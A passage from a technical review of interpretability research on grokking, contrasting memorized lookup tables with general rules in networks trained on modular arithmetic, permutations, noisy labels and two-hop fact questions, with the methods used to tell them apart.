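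They propose that this network uses an algorithm called the *Pizza*, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On the seven-step circle, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction 231.4°, at 0.90 of the radius from the center. The midpoint of 6 and 3 lies in the same direction, at 0.22 of the radius. For 1 and 1, the midpoint is on the rim at 51.4°, exactly opposite. All three pairs have the answer 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the center. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

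The MLP can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that set negative inputs to zero. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This doubles the angle of the midpoint, and doubling either 231.4° or 51.4° gives 102.9°, the angle of the answer 2. The resulting score is

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. With one frequency, the Pizza gives the correct answer a score of 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3, while the Clock gives it 1.00 both times. The Pizza scores the correct answer low when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. It therefore needs several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

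Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two apart. Their *distance irrelevance* compares the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b to its spread among all pairs. A low value means the logit depends mostly on the difference, as expected for the Pizza. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. Another measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. The responses should match if the network starts by adding the two vectors. Their similarity was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

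They also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The network with constant attention then got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, compared with 100% for the network with ordinary attention.

The discovery of the Pizza shows that perfect accuracy and circular embeddings are not enough to identify a network's algorithm. It doesn't suggest that these networks store their answers, because Clock and Pizza are both general algorithms. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks to future work.

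### Permutations: two readings of the same networks

A larger disagreement arose over permutations. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. The full table has 14,400 entries, and the order of the two inputs matters, unlike in addition. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that this is a good test of generalization. If 40% of the pairs are used for training, the other 8,640 contain only familiar permutations in new combinations, so a network must learn the composition rule to get them right.

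Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task with matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. In this account, the embeddings are memorized lookup tables that supply ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the MLP multiplies the two. The network then scores each candidate c by the *trace*, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

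$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}$$

The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

In the main network, traces from just two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the MLP activations corresponding to the larger family's product ρ(a)ρ(b), the loss rose from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. They adapted the restricted and excluded losses to this task and found the same three phases. However, the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons that supposedly compute it, which fits this explanation less well. Most of the rest reflected the two inputs separately.

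Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical neuron's input from either permutation takes just a few distinct values, each shared by a whole set of permutations called a *coset*. One coset contains the 24 permutations that put object 5 in first place. For some neurons, the inputs from the two permutations cancel when the combined permutation has object 5 in first place. If they don't cancel, the neuron or a partner with the opposite sign becomes active and raises the logits of permutations outside the coset. Together, the neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place identify the answer by elimination.

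Across 228 trained networks, more than 99.2% of the neurons fitted some coset at least slightly, and most fitted one almost perfectly. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a trivial one-number case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They argue that the logits correlate with traces because both reflect how many cosets two permutations share. They also replaced the neurons' usual nonlinear function with the absolute value, which should make each neuron a cleaner switch if the coset account is right. Accuracy rose to 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

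*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identifies a structure that explains both sets of observations. Each neuron is built from a small set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. The simplest case has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. Such a neuron fits one family of matrices and is also constant on cosets.

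They tested the explanation by turning it into a program that reads a network's weights and computes an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach, without running the network on all 14,400 pairs. This test is well suited to separating rules from tables because each entry in a pure table has to be checked separately. A faster proof is possible only if the inputs share some computation and the explanation describes it correctly.

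Of 100 networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. Roughly half received a guarantee of 0%, although nearly all of them were accurate. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many deviated from the proposed structure. A program based on the coset account alone guaranteed nothing for any network, though this may be partly because its assumptions were unnecessarily pessimistic.

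Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. An intervention can refute an explanation, but a result that agrees with the explanation is weaker evidence, because a rival explanation may predict the same result. All three groups think that the networks replaced the table of 14,400 answers with a general rule, but they disagree about which rule. In this case, identifying the rule was much harder than ruling out the table.

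### A proposal for one common algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the different readings describe one algorithm at different levels of detail. The paper models this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on satisfy the first condition, and 10, 23, 36 and so on satisfy the second. Both lists are also cosets. Because 7 × 13 = 91 and the factors have no common divisor greater than 1, only 10 satisfies both conditions.

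A prime such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors except 1, so it has no exact cosets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, for example, the answers 1, 2 and 3 have positive scores at frequency 1, and the answers 2, 5 and 6 have positive scores at frequency 2. Only the correct answer, 2, is in both sets.

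They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network adds m randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus n, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For n = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of one million, 12 frequencies are enough, while a table of sums would need 10¹² entries. In trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

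The proposal covers many cases partly because it omits a lot of detail. Any wave is positive on one stretch of its circle, so almost any network built from waves will respond to approximate cosets. Because the description fits both Clock and Pizza, it can't explain why one network's logits depend on a − b and another's don't.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The researchers downloaded two of the original Clock and Pizza networks and examined the inputs to their MLP neurons. If the Clock had already added the angles by that point, the inputs should form the rim of a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as they would if attention had only added the two vectors.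 Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern.

If they are right, the accepted description of the best-known reverse-engineered algorithm is partly wrong. The embeddings would still be periodic and the network would still use five frequencies, but it would combine the two numbers differently. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits remain, though, so the two types of network may begin in the same way and diverge later, or they may differ only in degree.

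### Image generators and other ways of training

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines how far these results depend on the type of network and the way it learns. The researchers taught addition modulo 23 to a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. The letters A to W stood for 0 to 22, and the model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. The researchers put each pair and its reverse either both in the training data or both in the test data, so remembering the answer to 5 + 20 could not have helped with 20 + 5.

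The model memorized first and generalized much later. When each letter had one fixed picture, Kim and colleagues found four main frequencies inside the model, along with the products of sines and cosines that the trigonometric identities require. When each letter had 256 different pictures, the model did the arithmetic early in denoising and improved the drawing afterwards.

To find out when the arithmetic ended, they inserted a noisy picture of a wrong answer at different moments and checked whether the model still corrected it. After a certain point it no longer did. They could predict that point by measuring when the model's internal activity stopped concentrating on a few frequencies (R² = 0.84). This internal measure succeeds more directly than the restricted loss because it predicts how the model will respond to an intervention, but to use it, researchers still need to know that the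 arithmetic uses a few frequencies.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31 using different learning rules, the methods that turn errors into weight changes. Some rules produced only memorization. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based computation, but the number of neurons involved varied widely. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer used the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of equal strength, the figure rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

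The more spread-out circuits were more robust to random deletion of neurons. The concentrated ones adapted about twice as fast to subtraction, largely by using neurons that had hardly contributed before. Circuit size is therefore weak evidence of whether a network has learned a rule, since the same computation can occupy just over half of a layer or nearly all of it.

It would also be an unreliable measure of progress. Under the standard method, almost all neurons took part when the network had just fitted its training data, and the circuit shrank to roughly 60% of the layer by the time test accuracy reached 95%. The networks with equal learning signals also formed the rule, but nearly every neuron was still in use at the end of training. A researcher who had seen only networks trained by the standard method might take the shrinking as a sign that a rule was forming, and so miss the rule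 in the others.

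## Stored exceptions and a general rule in one network

The modular addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied contained both a memorized table and a developing general rule for much of their training, but the table eventually disappeared. When the training data include exceptions, such as irregular verbs or mislabeled examples, a network can fit them only by storing them, even if it has also learned the rule. Researchers have partly worked out what determines the balance between memorization and the rule, and they have tried to remove the memorized part without damaging the rule.

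### What a table costs

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the shift from table to rule to a difference in cost. With weight decay, training minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where ‖θ‖, the *parameter norm*, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the weight decay. Even after a network gets every training pair right, it can reduce its prediction error by raising the logits of the right answers, which makes it more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which the second term penalizes. The *efficiency* of a circuit is how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm. If two circuits both answer the training pairs correctly, training should gradually strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other.

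A table becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new pair needs its own entry. A rule already gives the right answer for new pairs, so its efficiency stays the same. Suppose that a rule needs a norm of 10 to produce a certain logit, while a table needs 8 for 1,000 pairs and 16 for 4,000. The table is then more efficient for 1,000 pairs, and the rule is more efficient for 4,000. The two are equally efficient at a size in between, called the *critical dataset size*.

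Varma and colleagues argue that the rule takes over late only if it is more efficient than the table and the network learns it more slowly. They simulated two competing circuits, and the delay vanished when the rule developed as quickly as the table. When they made the rule less efficient than the table, it never took over.

They then measured efficiency in transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To measure memorization, they used networks trained on random labels. To measure the general rule, they used networks in which the Fourier algorithm accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, but the Fourier networks did not. However, efficiency varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the Fourier networks.

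### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the explanation is right, a network should lose its rule when the training set becomes too small. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset of them. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed perfect. They call this *ungrokking*. The drop was sharp and came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this because the critical size depends only on the two circuits' relative efficiency.

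Every example in the second round of training agreed with the rule, and the network had already answered all of them correctly. A finding that a network uses a rule therefore applies only to the weights researchers examined. Further training can make the finding outdated, even when that training looks harmless.

Near the critical size, neither circuit should have much of an advantage, so a network might keep both and reach only middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this *semi-grokking* and found it hard to produce. Of the 200 networks they trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly ended in this state, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling score for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. An incomplete bag of heuristics could also produce a score like 83%, so identifying the cause requires looking inside the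 network.

The critical size is less definite in practice than in the theory. One semi-grokking network reached about 70% accuracy with about 2,000 training pairs, but networks that had started with the rule still scored about 70% with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. The starting point therefore affects which circuits a network ends up with, and Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified. They also acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, which their account doesn't explain. Finally, they assume that no circuits lie between the table and the rule, which would be false if a network used a bag of heuristics.

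### When the shift happens

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how long the shift takes under 384 combinations of task, network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Their times roughly followed

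$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where H is the width, D the fraction of all pairs used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data made the network generalize about four times sooner, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times sooner. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. It describes the total time to generalize, including runs in which the rule appeared with little or no delay.

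Kataria also conjectures that weight decay below about 1.0 keeps the table stable, so that the network never generalizes. At a weight decay of 0.1, fewer than 60% of the runs succeeded. That conflicts with the finding of Varma and colleagues that the strength of weight decay hardly affects where a network ends up. The conflict may arise because some of the failed runs needed more than the 150,000 steps they were given. By Kataria's formula, the shift takes about 4.4 times as long when weight decay is reduced tenfold.

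*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) trained transformers of different sizes on modular division and separately measured how long they took to learn to answer unseen pairs and to memorize random labels containing as much information as the training set. Small models generalized before they could have memorized, so they showed no delay. As models grew, memorization time fell faster than generalization time, and consistent grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten prime moduli, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking began in models about 32% smaller than predicted.

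The same measurements can also rule out a pure table. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, half of the table has 6,328 entries of about 6.85 bits each, or roughly 43,300 bits. Storing it would take about 55,000 parameters, and the smallest models that answered nearly everything correctly were slightly below that size. The margin is small and the capacity is an estimate, but the method doesn't require unseen test items. It works only for networks too small to hold the table, which excludes large language models on most tasks.

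Their fitted formulas also predicted that for moduli above about 168, no size of model would consistently show a delay, because memorizing so many pairs would always take longer than finding the rule. They found five exceptions, at moduli 173, 181 and 191, and none at the larger moduli they tried (193, 197 and 199). Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the delay differently in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*. They argue that the weights almost stop moving once the network has memorized its data, and report that randomly swapping some of the weights shortens the delay.

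### Deliberately wrong labels

A network that has learned the rule gives the same answers on correctly labeled training pairs whether or not it has also stored them. Wrong labels make storage detectable, because the rule cannot produce them. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. They trained on half of the 9,409 pairs and assigned random answers to 35% of that half, about 1,650 pairs. Without weight decay, the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also got nearly all the unseen pairs right.

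To find out which neurons did what, the researchers used the fact that the rule needs periodic weights. Each neuron has one weight for every possible value of the first number, another set for the second number, and a third for the possible answers. From the strengths ũ_k of the waves in each set's Fourier transform, they computed the *inverse participation ratio*:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde{u}_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |\tilde{u}_k|^2\right)^2}$$

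If n components have equal strength and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/n, so it is 1 when only one component is nonzero and 1/97 when all 97 are equal. A neuron's score is the average ratio over its three sets of weights. In networks that had learned both the rule and the wrong answers, the scores formed two groups, one high and one low.

Doshi and colleagues then deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest scores, accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily, while accuracy on the correct labels and on unseen pairs stayed high. Total training accuracy leveled off around 65%, the share of labels that were correct. When they started with the highest scores, the network lost accuracy on the unseen pairs and the correctly labeled ones but still reproduced the wrong labels. Together, the results are good evidence of two separate groups of neurons, since a single deletion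 experiment could have shown only that one task was more fragile.

Weight decay had much the same effect as deleting the low-scoring neurons. With enough of it, almost all neurons became periodic, and the network gave the true sum even for pairs mislabeled in the training data. Training accuracy then stayed near 65% while test accuracy was 100%. Batch normalization, which rescales neuron outputs during training, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence.

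### A rule that the test score misses

The two groups are less distinct in other networks. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained wider networks with a different nonlinear function on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. At 80%, only about 1,280 of about 6,380 training pairs had the right answer. The networks did poorly on unseen pairs, so an ordinary held-out test would suggest they had learned little more than a table.

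For each neuron, the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in its output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The filtered network was almost perfect on unseen pairs, while the discarded part still reproduced most of the wrong labels. Sorting whole neurons into a memorizing group and a rule-computing group worked much less well, which suggests that many neurons do both.

The filter forces every neuron to be periodic, but it can't create the whole rule, because the rule also requires the waves to be aligned. The shift of a neuron's output wave must equal the sum of the shifts of its two input waves, and the filter doesn't change the shifts. Liu and Lu found that the output shifts closely matched these sums. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports the same alignment in strongly periodic neurons at every noise level tested, although noisier labels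 left fewer such neurons. So the networks had learned the rule, and memorized answers were hiding it. But as with the restricted loss, the researchers could recover the rule only because they already knew what it looked like.

### Wrong sums in a small language model

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, looked for the same separation in small transformers trained from scratch as language models. One task was adding four-digit numbers, and 5% of the 40,000 training examples had answers that were wrong in every digit. The model first learned to add, and by step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It started to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. This order is the reverse of grokking, so whether the table or the rule appears first depends on the setup.

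The trained model still computed the correct answer before producing the memorized one. Before the last layer, the logit lens showed the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In a second task, which involved chains of relationships between people, erasing the intermediate person from the activations also made the model worse at recalling wrong answers. The model seems to have built its memory of these answers partly on the steps of the rule, rather than linking each question directly to its stored answer.

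For addition, Du and colleagues traced this to small changes in individual neurons. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The true answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, which falls in the second range, but the training data gave 6108. After the model memorized that answer, the neuron's activation for this problem was 0.18, compared with 2.07 in an earlier copy of the model. Putting the earlier copy's activations back into the later layers removed much of the memorization and left performance on unseen problems almost intact.

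The memorized answers were thus small changes to neurons that also computed the general rule, so deleting those neurons would damage both. The researchers could undo the changes because they had saved a copy of the model from before it memorized anything. Someone who receives only the finished model usually has no such copy.

### Memorized text and the curvature of the loss

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on *curvature*, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change in a particular direction. The method needs neither an earlier copy of the model nor a description of the rule. For a single memorized passage, some directions are very sharp, because small changes along them make the model forget the passage. Different passages depend on different directions, so each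 of these looks nearly flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts rely on remain curved in the average.

The researchers applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They split each weight matrix W into components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

The v's are the main patterns in the activations entering the matrix, and the u's are the main patterns in the error signals on its output side. Each component's approximate curvature is the product of the strengths of its two patterns. In the MLPs of three of the 32 layers, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

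The edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which uses examples of memorized text to learn what to remove, did about as well on the training passages, but the model could still complete 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its other abilities declined by very different amounts.

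| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source text | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

On the GSM8K word problems, the edited model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

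Merullo and colleagues think the model may have memorized its arithmetic, but they also suggest that arithmetic may depend on precise, specialized directions that little other text uses. A general procedure for addition would also look flat in the average if few passages needed it. The same problem appears in their results on facts, where the edit barely affected common types, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy on the rarest type, the chief executives of companies, by 78%. No rule gives either type of fact, so the model must have stored both. The method therefore seems to separate widely used weights from rarely used ones, which only partly matches the difference between a rule and a table.

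The researchers had a clearer test in image classifiers, because they had chosen which labels were wrong. They gave random labels to 10% of a classifier's training images, and the trained classifier gave the wrong label for 81.6% of them. The edit reduced this to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of these images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As in modular addition, removing the stored answers revealed correct ones that the network could already compute. The researchers had not planted wrong answers in the language model's arithmetic, so we can't tell from the drop in accuracy whether the edit removed stored sums or part of a procedure for adding.

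## Two-step fact questions: generalization without the expected circuit

A model has to memorize a person's birth year because no rule produces it, but it can use a rule to combine memorized facts. Suppose a model has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. It should then be able to say when Barack's wife was born, even if that question never appeared in training. Researchers call this a *two-hop* question, and Michelle is its *bridge entity*.

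A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Michelle" and then look up her birth year. The models in the experiments below must answer immediately, so any intermediate step has to happen inside the network. A lookup table would link "Barack, wife, born in" directly to 1964 without identifying Michelle. A general procedure would first find Michelle, then apply "born in" to the person it found. If the model uses the general procedure, some activation should represent Michelle, and replacing it with the activation for another person should change the answer to that person's birth year.

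### Facts stored in the wrong layers

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on an invented network of facts with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 relations to randomly chosen entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. The models learned all of these as single facts, but the two-hop training questions used only 95% of them. The other 2,000, the *reserved facts*, appeared only on their own.

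A model whose training data included 273,600 two-hop questions fitted that data within about 14,000 steps. At that point, its accuracy on new questions that combined two ordinary facts was at most 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly, so it had grokked, much like the modular addition networks. On questions that combined two reserved facts, it still scored zero after two million steps.

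Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. This task needs two facts as well, and the models again generalized only after long training. But here they also succeeded with reserved facts.

The researchers used the logit lens and activation patching to find out why. In the two-hop task, the lower layers find the bridge entity, which appears by layer 5 at the position of the first relation ("wife"). The upper layers then use it and the second relation to look up the second fact. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use a fact stored only in the lower ones. The model therefore needs a second copy of every fact that serves as a second step, but training doesn't reward making that copy unless the fact appears as a second step in the training data, and reserved facts never do. In the comparison task, the model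 looks up both facts in parallel in the lower layers and compares them higher up, so one copy of each is enough.

This account also suggests why the models generalized at all. A model that memorized everything would have to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers, while the two-step circuit needs at most 80,000 entries. Varma and colleagues had explained grokking by a similar difference in efficiency, but they emphasized the size of the training set. Wang and colleagues found that adding entities did not change the relative timing of generalization if the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts stayed the same, and that raising this ratio made the models generalize sooner. The two findings are compatible because adding entities at a fixed ratio makes both the table and the circuit larger.

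Later experiments support the explanation. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) removed certain facts from the second step of the training questions. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second step, even though it could use them as the first. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only the upper layers on the reserved facts, which they supplied as pairs of internal activations instead of words. This substantially improved the model's answers to questions that needed a reserved fact as the second step, although the extra training contained no two-step questions.

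Wang and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy, which is to share weights between the lower and upper layers. When the first four layers and the last four used the same weights, the model learned to combine reserved facts, though much more slowly than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues reached 84% on questions with two reserved facts this way. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that a four-layer block failed on such questions when run once but succeeded when run twice. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation as two passes, never got any of them right.

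### Fake grokking

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that a weight-sharing model can pass the test on reserved facts without having learned the two-step procedure. They trained a weight-sharing transformer on a dataset of the same size, with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, 5% of which were reserved. They included about 18 two-hop training questions for every ordinary fact, which is nearly all the possible ones, because each fact leads to an entity with about 19 ordinary facts of its own.

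Applying the logit lens to every layer showed whether the correct bridge entity appeared while the model computed its answer. With the standard training data, the model fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the bridge entity consistently on questions about reserved facts. It took much longer to learn to use that entity to find the answer, and its accuracy settled only after a million steps.

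He and colleagues then added training questions that paired a reserved fact with an ordinary one. Suppose Barack's marriage to Michelle and Michelle's birth year are both reserved facts. Some added questions use the first fact, such as what Barack's wife does for a living, and others use the second, such as when Malia's mother was born. The question of when Barack's wife was born, which requires both reserved facts, stays in the test.

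With both types added, the model learned much faster. Within 300,000 steps, every correct test answer came with a correctly recovered bridge. The circuit can therefore form without a long delay before generalization.

With only the second type added, accuracy on the test questions still rose long after the model had fitted its training data, which matches the usual description of grokking. But the models did not reach these answers through a correctly recovered bridge, so He and colleagues call this *fake grokking*. The accuracy curve alone would not have distinguished these models from the others.

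It may seem impossible to answer new two-hop questions without finding the bridge. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, describe a model that does so. Its output for a question X is

$$f(X) = \Big(\sum_{t} E_{x_t}\Big) W$$

where E holds a vector for each token and W turns the sum into a score for every possible answer. Each token in the question therefore contributes a fixed list of scores, and the model adds the lists together. It has no second step that could use the result of a first.

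The researchers trained this model on single facts and on trivial examples in which a bridge entity was both the question and the answer. It answered two-hop questions correctly without having seen any in training. In the earlier example, Michelle's list has high scores for both Michelle and 1964. Barack's list has a high score for Michelle. Because training tends to produce solutions in which related tokens share structure, Barack's list also comes to have a high score for 1964. The relations only determine whether the answer should be a person or a year.

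This shortcut works well when each subject has one possible final answer. As Lin and colleagues raised the number of possible answers from one to nine, accuracy fell, and a standard GPT-2 model showed a similar decline. This suggests that GPT-2 also relied on direct associations, but different mechanisms could produce similar accuracy curves. The fake-grokked models may use a similar shortcut, although nobody has shown that they do.

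### Adding new facts

A model that has learned to combine facts should be able to do the same with facts it learns later. To test this, He and colleagues made up 2,000 new facts about existing entities and continued training the model on them. To keep the model from forgetting what it had learned, they also included 8,000 of the old facts, along with the two-hop questions those facts could answer. None of the training questions combined a new fact with another fact.

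| Two-hop training on reserved facts | Answers pass through the bridge | New fact first, old fact second | Old fact first, new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but very long training | Yes | Works almost at once | Fails |
| Reserved facts in both positions | Yes | Works almost at once | Fails |
| Reserved facts in second position only (fake grokking) | No | Fails | Fails |

The fake-grokked models memorized the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones. The models with the circuit could use a new fact as the first step but not as the second. If such a model learned that Peter's wife is Michelle, it could give the year Peter's wife was born. But if it learned a new fact about Michelle, such as her favorite color, it could not name the favorite color of Barack's wife. It still identified Barack's wife as Michelle but failed to look up the new fact about her.

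So even the better models had not learned a fully general algorithm, which would work with any two facts they know. He and colleagues argue that grokking gradually connects stored facts to a circuit that forms early in training. The models would need either another long period of training or many more example questions to use new facts in the second position.

Weight sharing doesn't solve this problem, even though it lets both steps use the same stored facts. One possible reason is that the second step starts from an internal activation for Michelle rather than from her name. In Zhang and colleagues' weight-sharing model, the activation for a recovered bridge had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to an early-layer activation for the same entity when the input named it. Without weight sharing, the similarity was about zero. The two activations in the weight-sharing model are close but not identical,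 so a fact learned from the name may not be immediately available from the recovered bridge.

### How much the bridge check explains

Looking inside the models revealed a difference that the original test had missed, and the test on new facts later found the same difference. The second test is separate evidence because it measures only answers and doesn't depend on the logit lens. It also shows that a behavioral test could have exposed the fake-grokked models. The internal check had the advantage of working on the original questions, without new facts or further training.

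The evidence that the missing bridge caused the failure is weaker. The fake-grokked models differed from the others in training data as well as internal activity, and the data could have affected how they handled new facts in some other way. He and colleagues tried only a few training regimes, because runs often took more than a million steps, and they don't know which other regimes produce fake grokking. All their models shared weights between layers and learned from invented facts with one token per entity.

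The check can also give a false impression of success. Ye and colleagues applied the logit lens to models that had memorized their training questions but couldn't yet answer new ones. The lens recovered the bridge in 92.1% of cases when the first fact was ordinary and in 67.7% when it was reserved. One reason is that these transformers process text from left to right, so at the word "wife" the model has not yet reached "born in". Its activations there are the same as for the single question of who Barack's wife is, and training has taught it to answer that question with "Michelle".

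Ye and colleagues therefore used activation patching to test whether the model could use the bridge. For example, patching the activation for Michelle into a question about someone else's employer should make the model name Michelle's employer. This hardly ever worked while the model was only memorizing, but it worked once the model could generalize. Wang and colleagues also found that the bridge was present from the start but at first had very little effect on the answer. This type of intervention could have strengthened the case made by He and colleagues.

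### Two-hop questions in pretrained language models

Language models trained on ordinary text can answer some two-hop questions without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. The questions were designed so that guessing and memorized answers would not help. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cannot be turned off, so there is a small chance that some of its answers relied on hidden reasoning.

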